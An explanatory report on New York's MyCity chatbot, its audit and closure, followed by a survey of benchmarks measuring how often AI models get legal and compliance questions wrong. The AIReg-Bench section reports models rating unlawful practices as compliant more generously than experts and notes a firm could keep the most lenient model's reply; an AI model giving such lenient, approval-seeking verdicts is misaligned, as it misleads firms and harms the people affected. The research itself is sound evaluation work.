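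Accuracy figures became public only with the audit, on 30 December 2025. The technology office claimed that more than 95% of responses were accurate every week and that there were "nearly zero hallucinations". The auditors objected that the office had calculated accuracy from the number of recorded prompts instead of the number of questions people asked. Calculated from questions, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. The office had also left out responses it labelled as having "room for improvement", and its reports recorded no inconsistent answers, although the auditors found some easily.

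Neither version gives an error rate for compliance advice, because the figures cover everything people asked, including questions about city services unrelated to the law. The figures also date from more than a year after The Markup's tests. Nobody has published an error rate for legal questions alone, or for the bot as it was in March 2024.

The two sides also disagreed about user ratings. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated only 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported 71% negative feedback, while the technology office put it at around 2.25% of all responses. Fifty out of 2,200 is about 2.3%, so both were probably counting much the same complaints but dividing by different totals. Ratings would be a poor guide to the quality of compliance advice in any case, because an owner who hopes to keep some of the tips and is told this is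 fine has no reason to complain.

It is unknown whether any business acted on a wrong answer. The Markup wrote in 2024 that it was hard to tell, and neither its report on the closure nor the audit names a business that did. Rigie said that an owner had pointed out inaccuracies. An owner who acted on one would have little reason to announce it, except perhaps to plead reliance on an official statement after getting caught. The city could not easily have traced such a case, because it said it would review questions to improve the answers but otherwise delete the bot's data within 30 days, and Fraser told the council that it collected nothing that identified users, according to citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024).

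### The closure

Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams on 1 January 2026, announced the end of the bot that month while explaining a $12 billion gap in the city's budget. Mamdani called the bot "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. A spokesperson said a member of the transition team had seen the reporting by The Markup and THE CITY and suggested cutting the bot to save money.

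Building the chatbot's foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000, but The Markup could not establish what the city paid to keep the chatbot running. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group, testified to the city council that the city's master agreement with Microsoft was not public.

The bot was gone by 4 February 2026, some 22 months after the investigation. VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot* quotes a notice on the bot's page, which began by announcing that the beta test had ended and then immediately directed visitors to the city's main website for information.

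City agencies still use other AI systems. A law passed in 2025 requires the city to set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which would assess the risks of such systems and take complaints from the public. The office was due by June 2026, and the city budgeted $1.4 million for six employees. In July, City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign that the office existed.

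## Tests of how often AI legal answers are wrong

Nobody has published an error rate for the legal answers of New York's chatbot, but researchers have measured how often many other systems get the law wrong. On one set of hard questions about American law, the best models of late 2026 gave a complete, properly sourced answer a little over half the time. Failure rates in other tests from the same year range from about 1% to more than 90%, largely because the tests set different tasks and count different things as failures. None of these tests measured how often a model approves an unlawful plan to use surveillance or personal data.

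### Five kinds of error

A legal *authority* is a statute, regulation or court decision that supports a claim about the law. The most notorious error is inventing one, and lawyers have filed court papers that cited non-existent cases as a result. A model without retrieval writes a citation by predicting a plausible continuation of the text. Case citations follow such a regular pattern (two names, a volume, a page) that a false one looks like a real one. In *LegalCiteBench* (2026), a test built from 1,000 American court opinions, even the strongest models scored below 7 out of 100 when they had to recall or complete citations from memory. Retrieval should make this error rarer, because the model can copy the citation from a document, but the model may still rely on memory if the search finds nothing.

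A model can also cite a real authority that does not support its claim. When it answers without retrieving documents, it may cite a well-known case for a point the court never decided. Retrieval does not remove this risk, because a search tends to favour documents on the same topic as the question, whether or not they answer it. New York's chatbot, for example, linked its false answer about tips to a page on tip reporting. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of court matters involving AI hallucinations, in which 933 of the 2,203 entries involved a real authority cited for a proposition it did not support.

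A third error is to rely on outdated law, such as the AI Act's original deadlines. The old rule can come from the model's training data or, when the system retrieves sources, from an old web page.

When an AI system applies the law of the wrong place, it is often because the question did not mention one. A model answering from its training data will probably favour the legal system that appears most in that data. A search that does not filter by country may return an American page to a Polish employer, and the resulting answer can describe American law accurately but not apply in Poland.

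The last kind of error is an omitted exception. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure sets a 30-day limit, so a model that answers "yes" can cite a real, current and relevant rule. But the next subparagraph allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A model without retrieval may recall only the general rule, which it has probably seen most often, and a retrieval system may fetch the passage with the rule but miss the one with the exception.

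In that example, the mistake leaves the person less time to prepare an appeal. In compliance advice, the harm depends on what the model omits. The answer will be a wrong "permitted" if the model omits a ban that overrides a general permission, and a wrong "prohibited" if it omits an exemption from a ban.

### The early measurements

Matthew Dahl and colleagues published the first large set of measurements in 2024. They sent more than 200,000 queries to each of three models, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, according to a summary by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. The questions were about federal court cases and ranged from who wrote an opinion to whether two cases were in tension. The models did worse on more complex tasks. Their hallucination rates were between 58% and 88%, and Llama 2 had the highest.

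Companies that sell legal research tools said that retrieval had solved the problem of hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", a narrower promise than it may sound, since a link can lead to a real case that does not support the answer. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such claims in a preregistered study, fixing their method before collecting results. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or falsely claimed that a source supported it. By that definition, the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. GPT-4 without retrieval did worse, by a margin that Stanford HAI described as substantial.

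Papers from 2026 still quote both sets of figures, but the models tested are several generations old. The figures are now better evidence about the vendors' marketing in 2024 than about a chatbot a firm might use today.

### Legal Research Bench

A more recent test, *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), has 413 open-ended questions on American law, written and reviewed by 15 practising attorneys. Each question took about four hours to prepare and came with a reference answer and a list of criteria that a correct answer must meet. The models worked as agents with up to three hours per question, and could search the web and case law, open documents and look up passages in them.

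An answer passes only if it meets every criterion and every cited link leads to the authority claimed. Drozdov and colleagues chose this *all-pass* grading because one missed exception or outdated rule can change a legal conclusion. The grading is severe because the average question has 9.4 criteria. A model with a 90% chance of meeting each of nine criteria, independently, would meet all nine only 39% of the time.

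Of 13 models released between February and June 2026, the best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of questions, and the weakest passed on 12.6%. With partial credit, the models earned between 68% and 86% of the available points. Even so, 29.5% of all answers missed at least one of the most heavily weighted criteria, which include the central legal conclusion. Another 4.3% met every criterion and failed only because of a bad source.

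Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell to 8.7% when it had to answer in one go without tools, so it relied heavily on being able to look things up. But searching more did not make a model more reliable. Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 tool calls per question and passed on 15.5%, while Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 29 calls. All the models did worse when they had to reconcile several authorities: the average pass rate was 20.4% on those questions and 29.9% on the rest. The call centre's question is one of the harder ones because it involves both the AI Act and the GDPR.

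Another model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers. In a check on 341 criteria, it agreed with the majority of three attorneys 87.4% of the time. The attorneys agreed with one another 83.4% of the time, so the choice of grader probably does not explain the low scores.

Some newer models do better. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the benchmark's live leaderboard (Vals AI, *Legal Research Bench*, 2026) on 5 November 2026 with 55.77%. Three models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, shared second place with 55.29%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 208 held-out questions and, if so, the leader got one more question right than the models in second place. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.75% on the leaderboard, close to its original result, so the later models' gain of about 12 points is unlikely to come from easier questions. However, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 39.42%, slightly below the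 older GPT-5.5.

The benchmark has no category for data protection. The closest is administrative and regulatory law, where the best model gave passing answers to 69.7% of 66 questions.

### The newest models

The November leaderboard does not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, both released that month. Both appear in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, which uses 120 private tasks from the legal AI company Harvey. In a typical task, a model receives a set of documents, such as the contracts of a company that a client wants to buy, and must write a report on them. A report must meet every criterion to pass, and it gets no credit if it contains a *material* hallucination, an error that would mislead a reader on a substantive point.

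GPT-6.2 Astra scored 15.0% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 7.2%. Astra for Law 6.2 scored highest, at 20.8%. *Introducing Astra for Law* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the first version of that product as OpenAI's general model with settings, tools and context for legal work. The tested version also has a legal search index.

The models got these low scores for very different reasons. GPT-6.2 Astra met 93.8% of the criteria and averaged only 0.06 material hallucinations per task, so it must have failed mostly by omitting points that a lawyer would need. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 0.75 material hallucinations. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met even more of the criteria, 96.0%, but averaged 1.68 and scored 8.9%. The hallucination check compares each report with the supplied documents, so a low count is better evidence that a model describes those documents accurately than that it states the law correctly.

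### Retrieval and the GDPR

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested retrieval-based systems on the law that matters most to the home-repair company. They built eight systems by combining two search methods with four models, then asked 149 questions about the GDPR and 168 about Luxembourg's civil law. Depending on the system, 8% to 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence did not support. GPT-5, released in 2025, was the newest model tested and generally the best, so current systems may well do better.

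On the GDPR questions, the better search method for GPT-5 depended on the definition of a hallucination. GPT-5 made an unsupported claim in 20.1% of its answers when it used keyword search, and in 36.2% when the search matched texts by meaning. Das and colleagues also used a stricter definition that counted only claims the evidence contradicted. By that definition, the rates were 10.7% with keyword search and 5.3% with search by meaning. Some of the stricter rates for civil law are higher than the looser ones, which should be impossible if every contradicted claim also counts as unsupported, so the exact figures should be read with some caution.

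Questions from a legal expert's point of view generally produced fewer hallucinations than those from a citizen's or an official's. The repair company's manager is closer to the citizen. Questions with a false premise were especially likely to produce errors when people drafted them by hand.

### When the right authority is missing

Demir tested whether models can recognize that the right authority is missing, which New York's chatbot failed to do when asked about cash. The test uses 5,314 passages from American court opinions in which a court cites an earlier case and summarizes its holding, the point of law it decided. The summary was blanked out, and the model had to choose the correct holding from five candidates or answer that none fitted. In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so "none" was the right answer.

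Six generative language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the items that did not contain the correct one. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best and the much older GPT-4o-mini did worst. The models rarely made the opposite mistake, choosing "none" in fewer than 8% of the items that did contain the correct holding. Demir thinks this happens because developers train and grade models on tasks where guessing can earn credit but admitting uncertainty cannot.

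More cautious systems avoid some wrong answers but also miss some right ones. Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the items where none was right. It also declined to choose in 26% of the items where the right answer was available. Demir then tried accepting Gemini's answer only when another decision model agreed with it. This cut wrong citations from 18.4% of items to 9.4%, but raised the share sent to a person for unnecessary review from 3.0% to 12.7%. A law firm might accept the extra reviewing, but the repair company has no lawyer to do it.

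The generative models in this test were mostly small and cheap, ran on low reasoning settings and could not search for more information. The most capable models might abstain more often, so the 38% to 86% range may not apply to all chatbots.

### Citation errors across generations of ChatGPT

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether invented citations disappear as models improve. They gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference.

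The rate fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to check. The count leaves out real cases cited for arguments they do not support, so the full error rate must be higher.

*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, states that these results cover only the default models for people who used ChatGPT without paying. The study does not show that the best paid models got worse, and it covers no models from 2026. But a small firm without a legal budget may well be using the free version.

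AI can catch some of these errors. When Liu and colleagues planted mistakes in excerpts from legal briefs, GPT-5 with search tools found 84.4% of the mistakes. But its F1 score, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, was 55.0%, which implies that more than half of its warnings were false alarms.

### Evidence in the models' favour

In blind comparisons, law professors preferred AI models' answers to their colleagues' about 75% of the time. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited sixteen professors who teach contract law in the United States. The professors answered questions like those students bring to office hours, then made 2,918 comparisons between human and AI answers. They flagged 3.53% of the AI answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12.06% of their colleagues'. The models, Gemini 2.5 Pro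 and Google's NotebookLM, date from 2025, so newer ones would probably do at least as well.

The professors chose the answer they would rather give to a student, which doesn't directly measure whether the answer was correct. Longer answers tended to win, although length and style explained only part of the models' advantage. Still, an expert in contract law would presumably notice a plain misstatement of it, so the low rate of harmful answers is evidence of quality. It is weaker evidence of how well the models would answer a question on the AI Act, because first-year contract law changes slowly and has been written about extensively, while an answer about the Act may depend on an amendment from July.

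Retrieval gave no clear benefit in this study. NotebookLM, unlike Gemini, could consult the course's casebook, but the professors preferred its answer in only 42% of direct comparisons on questions that the casebook answered.

LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes an experiment with 127 law students that had more favourable results for retrieval. Students who used Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, produced about as many hallucinations as those who used no AI, and they were much more productive. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval wrote better analysis but introduced hallucinations.

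Both studies compare AI with what people produce without it, but most of the error rates above come with no such comparison. Drozdov and colleagues report no score for lawyers on Legal Research Bench, and a busy lawyer might also miss one of nine criteria. A model that fails on 45% of the questions could still give the repair company better advice than it would otherwise get.

### Why the percentages cannot be compared

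Vals AI's own figures for legal research vary widely. According to LLRX, its October 2025 report found that ChatGPT reached 80% accuracy and specialist legal tools reached between 78% and 81%. In 2026, the best model in the original Legal Research Bench study scored 42.9%. The later test used different questions and gave no credit for partly correct answers, so the lower score does not show that the technology got worse.

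The format of a question can change how well the same models do on the same country's law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 1,042 questions. The best model got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right. When the models had to write their own answers, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness. That score measures how well an answer matches the experts' reference, so 0.45 does not mean that 55% of the answers were wrong. Only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct. Models whose answers scored higher for relevance tended to score lower for correctness, so a reader who judges an answer by whether it seems to address the question could be misled.

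Error rates also depend on whether they are measured per citation or per answer. Liu and colleagues found that 6.57% of GPT-5.1's citations were false. If a document contained ten citations, each with that chance of being false independently of the others, it would have about a 49% chance of containing at least one false citation. Magesh and colleagues' 17% to 33% is a share of answers, so GPT-5.1's lower figure does not show that it is more reliable than the tools they tested.

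### What this means for a yes-or-no question

The manager at the repair company asked whether tracking staff was allowed and got a short reply that cited no authority. The reply would pass a test for invented citations. It also gave the manager nothing to look up, whereas a careful reader may discover an error by checking a false citation.

All-pass failure rates probably overstate the risk that a short answer is wrong. A model can reach the right conclusion and still fail Legal Research Bench because it left out a supporting statute. The share of answers that missed a heavily weighted criterion, 29.5%, is a better guide for the manager. But that figure averages strong and weak models from the first half of 2026 on questions written to be hard, so a current model should do better on a routine question.

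The error rate could also be higher on the manager's question because it left out the evening logs and the dismissals, whereas the attorneys who wrote Legal Research Bench included the facts needed for an objective answer. A model could know the law perfectly and still answer "yes" when it should have found out more. Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that tests should give credit to a model that asks for a missing fact, limits its answer to what the law supports or corrects a false premise. They would not give full credit for refusing everything, since a refusal also withholds information the person could safely use.

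None of these tests reports wrongful permissions and wrongful prohibitions separately. That distinction matters more to the technicians than the overall error rate. A model that was wrong 10% of the time, but only by prohibiting lawful practices, would never approve the tracking app if it were unlawful, while a model that was wrong 5% of the time, always by permitting unlawful practices, sometimes would.

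## Tests of models as compliance assessors

In a smaller group of tests, which are closer to the repair company's question, a model reads a description of an AI system or a use of personal data and judges whether it complies with the law. One model from 2025 agreed with legal experts closely enough to stand in for any of three of them. But several others rated compliance too generously, and most of the published scores do not show how often a model judged something unlawful to be compliant.

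### How AIReg-Bench works

Marino and colleagues built AIReg-Bench from 120 extracts of technical documentation, the file in which the provider of a high-risk AI system shows how the system meets the AI Act. Hardly any real files are public, so the team had GPT-4.1 mini write fictional ones. The model invented systems for eight uses, including hiring, dismissal, credit scoring and detecting cheating in exams. For each system, it then wrote extracts that each covered one of five articles of the Act, on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The team steered a third of the extracts towards compliance and the rest towards a subtle breach.

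Two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student assessed the extracts. Each extract went to three of them, who rated the probability that it showed compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Ten models then did the same task with very similar instructions, and the team compared each model's score with the median of the three human scores.

The main measure of agreement is *weighted kappa*. It squares the gap between two scores, so a one-point gap counts as 1 and a four-point gap counts as 16. It then compares the total with the total expected by chance if each rater kept the same mix of high and low scores. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

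Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest kappa, at 0.863, and its scores were within one point of the experts' median on all but 7 of the 120 extracts. GPT-5 reached 0.849, and o3-mini had the lowest kappa, at 0.624. The team also used 60 extracts to test whether a model could replace one of three human annotators without making the scores less consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the test for all three annotators, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed for two, and the other seven models passed for none.

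### Leniency

*Leniency* is a model's tendency to rate compliance higher than human experts do on the same material. Marino and colleagues measured it as *signed bias* by subtracting the experts' median score from the model's score on each extract and averaging the results. A positive average means the model was more lenient than the experts.

Five of the ten models were lenient and five were strict. o3-mini was the most lenient, with a bias of +0.742 points. It scored above the experts' median on 54.2% of the extracts and below it on only 1.7%. GPT-4o had a bias of +0.458 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a bias of −0.225. GPT-5's bias was close to zero, at −0.067, because it scored 16.7% of the extracts too high and 25.8% too low, and these errors largely cancelled out in the average.

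Lenient models could still tell better systems from worse ones. o3-mini ranked the extracts slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4, which tended to score strictly. o3-mini's problem seems to have been that it scored too generously. A firm that knew this could require a 5 where it would otherwise accept a 4, but it would first have to measure the bias against expert ratings, which few firms have.

Asking the model to be stricter is an easier remedy, but it made GPT-4o less accurate overall. The standard prompt told models to be "rigorous but fair". When the team told GPT-4o to be "harsh but fair" instead, its bias fell from 0.458 to 0.125, but its kappa also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722, its average error grew from 0.558 points to 0.642, and it ranked the extracts less well. The harsh prompt evidently lowered some scores that had been right.

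Showing the model the text of the law worked better. When the team withheld the articles, GPT-4o's bias rose to 0.583 and its kappa dropped to 0.654. Legal training did not prevent leniency either in Saul-54B, an open model tuned on legal material. Its bias was +0.792, higher than that of any of the ten general models.

The most lenient and the strictest of the ten models differ by almost a full point on a five-point scale. A firm that wants approval can therefore give the same document to several models and keep the most lenient reply, without rewording its question.

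### When the experts disagree

All of these figures treat the median expert as correct, but the experts often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two annotators, with biases of −0.917 and +0.600. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. If the biases of people and models are comparable, the two annotators were further apart than any two of the ten models.

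The experts disagreed most about the risk management of a credit-scoring system, which two of them gave a 5 and the third gave a 1. Models are scored against the median, which is 5, so a model that answered 1 would get the largest possible error even though it agreed with one of the three experts.

A milder disagreement shows how hard the judgment can be. One extract described a system that predicts traffic hazards, trained mostly on data from affluent central districts. The outlying areas had about 35% of the road network but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system underestimated the risks there. The company admitted this, tried to correct it, and warned users about what remained. GPT-4.1 mini had written the extract to depict a breach of the Act's data rules. The experts scored it 2, 3 and 3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored it 3.

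A score of 3 means a "moderate" probability of compliance, which is an honest answer but leaves a firm unsure whether to go ahead. For a yes-or-no measure, Marino and colleagues counted scores of 4 and 5 as compliant and lower scores as non-compliant. The model and the experts can therefore differ by only one point, with one giving a 3 and the other a 4, and still disagree about compliance.

When three experts score a system 1, 5 and 5, it seems wrong to count a plain "permitted" as correct just because two of them would have said it. The firm needs to know that one expert thinks the system is probably unlawful, since a regulator might agree. A better test would give credit for reporting the disagreement and its cause. AIReg-Bench's scores alone are not enough for such a test, but its annotators also wrote explanations that later researchers could use.

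### What AIReg-Bench leaves out

The benchmark covers duties for high-risk systems but not banned practices. GPT-4.1 mini was instructed to avoid biometric technology and practices prohibited by Article 5, so the call centre's voice software would have been excluded on both grounds. A high score is therefore no evidence that a model can apply the ban on inferring emotions at work.

The extracts are also unusually candid. Marino and colleagues told GPT-4.1 mini not to create breaches that consisted of lies or missing details, so that the fault would lie in the system and not in the paperwork. This makes the test cleaner, but it excludes the problem at the repair company, where the manager never mentioned the evening logs. They also warn that developers could manipulate their documentation to get a better assessment. The annotators gave the extracts a median plausibility of 4 out of 5, but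 they were judging how the text read and had no real system to compare it with.

The newest models in the study are GPT-5 and Grok 4, both from 2025, and nobody seems to have published AIReg-Bench scores for later ones. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence. It compared five purpose-built assistants with three off-the-shelf systems, two of which used GPT-5.5, on 110 open questions about the AI Act written for the study. Only two of the purpose-built assistants consistently beat the off-the-shelf systems, though one of those two scored highly on every measure. A firm that buys a dedicated compliance tool may therefore get worse answers than from a general model with web search.

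Unlike AIReg-Bench, which concerns whether a described system complies, that test mostly concerns what the Act says. Its overall score also multiplies in conciseness, tone and speed, so an assistant that always took more than 100 seconds would score zero even if it were always right. That may suit a help desk, but a firm deciding whether to monitor its staff can wait longer for an answer.

### Sorting practices into permitted and prohibited

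Other researchers have tested models on the question the manager asked. *PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 6,000 cases under the GDPR, the AI Act and American law. For most of them, the model had to answer "permitted", "prohibited" or "not applicable".

When asked directly, GPT-4o-mini got 92% of the GDPR cases right and DeepSeek-R1 got 91%. The 2,462 prohibited cases are real and were collected from enforcement trackers and other public databases, while the 675 permitted cases come from companies' privacy policies and invented vignettes. A model could therefore score well by recognizing whether a text reads like a regulator's complaint or a company's notice, without applying the GDPR.

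The labels on the permitted cases are doubtful too. Li and colleagues treat the privacy policies of large technology companies as permitted because the companies drafted them carefully to meet privacy standards. Budapest Bank had also drafted documents about its legal position, but the regulator found they contained no real safeguards. A benchmark built on this assumption rewards a model for accepting a company's own account of its practices.

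No enforcement cases existed for the AI Act, so the team used an online questionnaire called the EU AI Act Compliance Checker. The team calls it official, but a non-profit runs it. A user answers multiple-choice questions and receives a verdict. The team worked through 3,000 combinations of answers and had GPT-4o write a short story to fit each one. GPT-4o-mini reached the same verdict as the questionnaire in 74% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 73%.

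All three small models that the team tested with a search tool became less accurate on the GDPR, and Mistral-7B fell from 72% to 43%. Accuracy improved when the researchers supplied the applicable provisions themselves, so the search tool was probably retrieving the wrong ones.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Mostly the same team used part of PrivaCI-Bench to test its ContextLens method. The GDPR portion of that test had 150 permitted cases and 478 prohibited ones. A program that always answered "prohibited" would be right 76% of the time. It would never approve a prohibited case, but it would also reject every lawful one. A program that always answered "permitted" would score 24%.

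High accuracy scores also don't show which kind of error a model made. Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly, got 92.03% of these cases right, which means 50 errors. Those 50 could all be lawful cases it called prohibited, which would be a third of the lawful cases, or all be unlawful cases it called permitted, which would be more than 10% of the unlawful ones.

Li and colleagues do not report the two kinds of error separately, but they also report macro-F1, which weights the permitted and prohibited cases equally. If Gemini always answered either "permitted" or "prohibited", the only split of its 50 errors that fits both scores is 28 wrong "permitted" answers and 22 wrong "prohibited" ones. On that estimate, it called 5.9% of the unlawful cases permitted and 14.7% of the lawful ones prohibited.

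How far a firm can trust a "permitted" answer also depends on how many of its plans are lawful. In the test, Gemini would have given 156 "permitted" answers, of which 28 (18%) were wrong. If nine out of ten of a firm's plans were lawful, and the model's error rates on lawful and unlawful plans were the same as in the test, it would correctly clear about 77 of every 100 plans and wrongly clear fewer than one. Less than 1% of its "permitted" answers would then be wrong. For a firm that asks only about its most doubtful plans, the share would be closer to 18%. Real error rates may be quite different because of how the benchmark chose its cases, but a firm can make the same calculation for its own plans using any test that reports the two rates separately.

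Tests should count "not applicable" as a clearance, along with "permitted", because a firm told that the AI Act does not apply to its software will go ahead just as it would after a "permitted". Mistral-7B, a small and now old model, recognized only 51% of the prohibited AI Act cases in PrivaCI-Bench. The published figures imply that it answered "permitted" only about six times in 3,000 cases. It labelled nearly all the prohibited cases it missed as "not applicable", so a count of wrong "permitted" answers would leave out almost all of these errors.

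### Breaking the law into questions

When researchers ask a model directly for a verdict, it reads the case and decides in one step, so nobody can be sure which rules it considered. In ContextLens, the model only answers questions, and a fixed program turns the answers into a verdict.

For the GDPR, Li and colleagues sorted the provisions into four levels. From highest to lowest, these are the rules on whether the law applies, special conditions (such as those on health data and employment), ordinary provisions (such as the lawful bases for using data), and general principles. The model marks each provision "yes", "no" or "not sure". Where the levels conflict, the higher one prevails. If the program finds no confirmed basis for permitting the practice, it answers "prohibited", because the team considers permitting a violation more damaging than raising a false alarm. For the AI Act, the model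 fills in the questionnaire described above.

The results, as percentages of cases judged correctly, differ sharply between the two laws:

| Model | AI Act, asked directly | AI Act, ContextLens | GDPR, asked directly | GDPR, ContextLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71 | 88 | 92 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 88 | 92 | 89 |
| GPT-5 | 75 | 86 | 88 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80 | 89 | 92 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 86 | 90 | 81 |

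The gains on the AI Act are partly circular. GPT-4o wrote each story from a set of answers to the questionnaire, the questionnaire determined which verdict counted as correct, and models using ContextLens then answered the same questions. The improvement shows that models can recover the answers from the story, which is useful, but it is weak evidence that they would judge a real system correctly, since the questionnaire could be wrong or incomplete.

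On the GDPR, where the method had no such advantage, none of these models improved and most got worse. By the same estimate, Gemini's wrong "prohibited" answers rose from 22 to 52. Its wrong "permitted" answers also rose, from 28 to 54, even though the team had designed the method to avoid them.

One of the team's examples shows how this can happen. A doctor's website had no privacy policy, which the GDPR does not allow. DeepSeek-R1 identified the failure to inform visitors, but the question it was given concerned only the lawful basis for using their data, and it concluded that a contract with patients might provide one. The program then cleared the website because its rules did not use the model's observation about the failure to inform visitors.

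The opposite error occurred in a case where Microsoft had updated its privacy policy and told users by email. The benchmark labels this permitted. Gemini could not confirm consent, a contract or any other legal basis from the short description, so the program answered "prohibited". Li and colleagues concede that the practice may be unlawful, in which case the benchmark's label is wrong.

Both descriptions were missing facts, as were nearly all the others. ContextLens found an average of about five to seven unknown factors in each GDPR case, depending on the model. GPT-4o-mini was more likely to be wrong about the lawful basis when a relevant fact was missing. The list of unknown factors may be the method's most useful output. For the repair company, it could have included whether staff were free to refuse the tracking, which the manager had no reason to think mattered.

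### Turning the law into code

*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) has a model rewrite the law as a computer program. For each provision, GPT-5 writes one test for whether it applies and another for whether the firm has complied, along with any effect on other provisions, such as an exception. A second prompt checks the code for gaps and errors, and the writing and checking can repeat up to ten times. The result includes a checklist of yes-or-no questions. For each case, a model adapts the questions to cover who acted, what they did, when and where. It marks each point as true, false or unknown, and the program works out which provisions the firm has broken.

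The questions about time matter in one of the team's Korean examples. A public agency passed 170 million facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 but did not publish the details of the outsourcing until October 2021. A model that judged the case directly found that the agency had disclosed the details. Code-as-Auditor checked whether it had done so in June 2020 and found a violation. In another example, staff had signed consent forms that did not say how long their employer would keep the data or that they could refuse. GPT-5 missed this problem when asked directly, and the problem closely resembles the one at the repair company.

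The team tested the method on PrivaCI-Bench and on 406 decisions by South Korea's data-protection authority. The Korean cases have the best labels of any in these tests because they come from a regulator with the power to decide the cases. But they are tidier than a manager's question, because GPT-5 summarized each one after investigators had established the facts.

On the Korean cases, a small model asked directly found 87.5% of the violations, but its F1 score of 29.4% implies that fewer than one in five of the violations it reported were real. With Code-as-Auditor, the same model found 80.0% of the violations, but about 42% of those it reported were real, and its F1 rose to 55.3%. On the AI Act, Code-as-Auditor almost eliminated false alarms but lowered the share of violations found from 96.0% to 84.5%. On the GDPR, that share rose slightly, from 72.8% to 74.7%.

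The method is a clear success by the usual measure, but it missed more violations of two of the three laws. That may be acceptable, because a compliance officer who gets four false alarms for every real one will probably start to ignore them all. But a missed violation could harm the people in the facial images more than a false alarm would.

It is also unclear how much the method helps strong models. The privacy results come from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, following code that GPT-5 had written. Kim and colleagues also compared the method with leading models of 2025 asked directly, on two tests from other areas of law. It beat the best of them by 1.3 percentage points on telemarketing rules, which is slightly more than the variation between runs, and by 1.4 points on tax law, which is well within that variation.

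### Rules as a safeguard

Checking a practice against fixed rules has advantages over asking for a verdict. A lawyer can inspect the rules once and a firm can reuse them. If the manager calls the software "wellbeing analytics", that does not affect the program, although it might affect the model that answers the questions. But a mistake in the rules affects every case they cover. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their checks show that the code is well formed, not that it means the same as the statute. Extra rounds of checking did not solve this, and performance fell after about ten rounds.

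The two methods also treat unknown facts in opposite ways. ContextLens answers "prohibited" when it cannot confirm a basis for the practice. Code-as-Auditor does not count an unproven fact as a violation, on the principle that whoever alleges a breach must prove it. That principle makes sense for an authority deciding whether to fine a firm, but it fits compliance advice badly because the GDPR requires the firm to be able to show that it complies. If the manager does not say whether staff could refuse, Code-as-Auditor's default would favour the app. It would be better to send the unknowns to a person as a list of questions to resolve, as Kim and colleagues suggest.

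Simpler rule-based tools are already in wide use. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 public tools, only two of which used AI to do the checking. The most popular had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Given a description of a system for recognizing emotions at work, at least one questionnaire correctly put it in the Act's "unacceptable risk" category and advised the user to reconsider. Ten of the 12 tools covered the Act's banned practices, but each of the duties that AIReg-Bench covers appeared in only four or five.

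A questionnaire can also go wrong before it applies any rule, because it relies on the user's answers. A manager who does not think of a stress score as an emotion will tick the wrong box and get a report that shows no problem. A chatbot could ask a follow-up question, but its answer may depend on the model behind it. One of the chatbots answered the same prompt incorrectly with GPT-4o and correctly with GPT-5.

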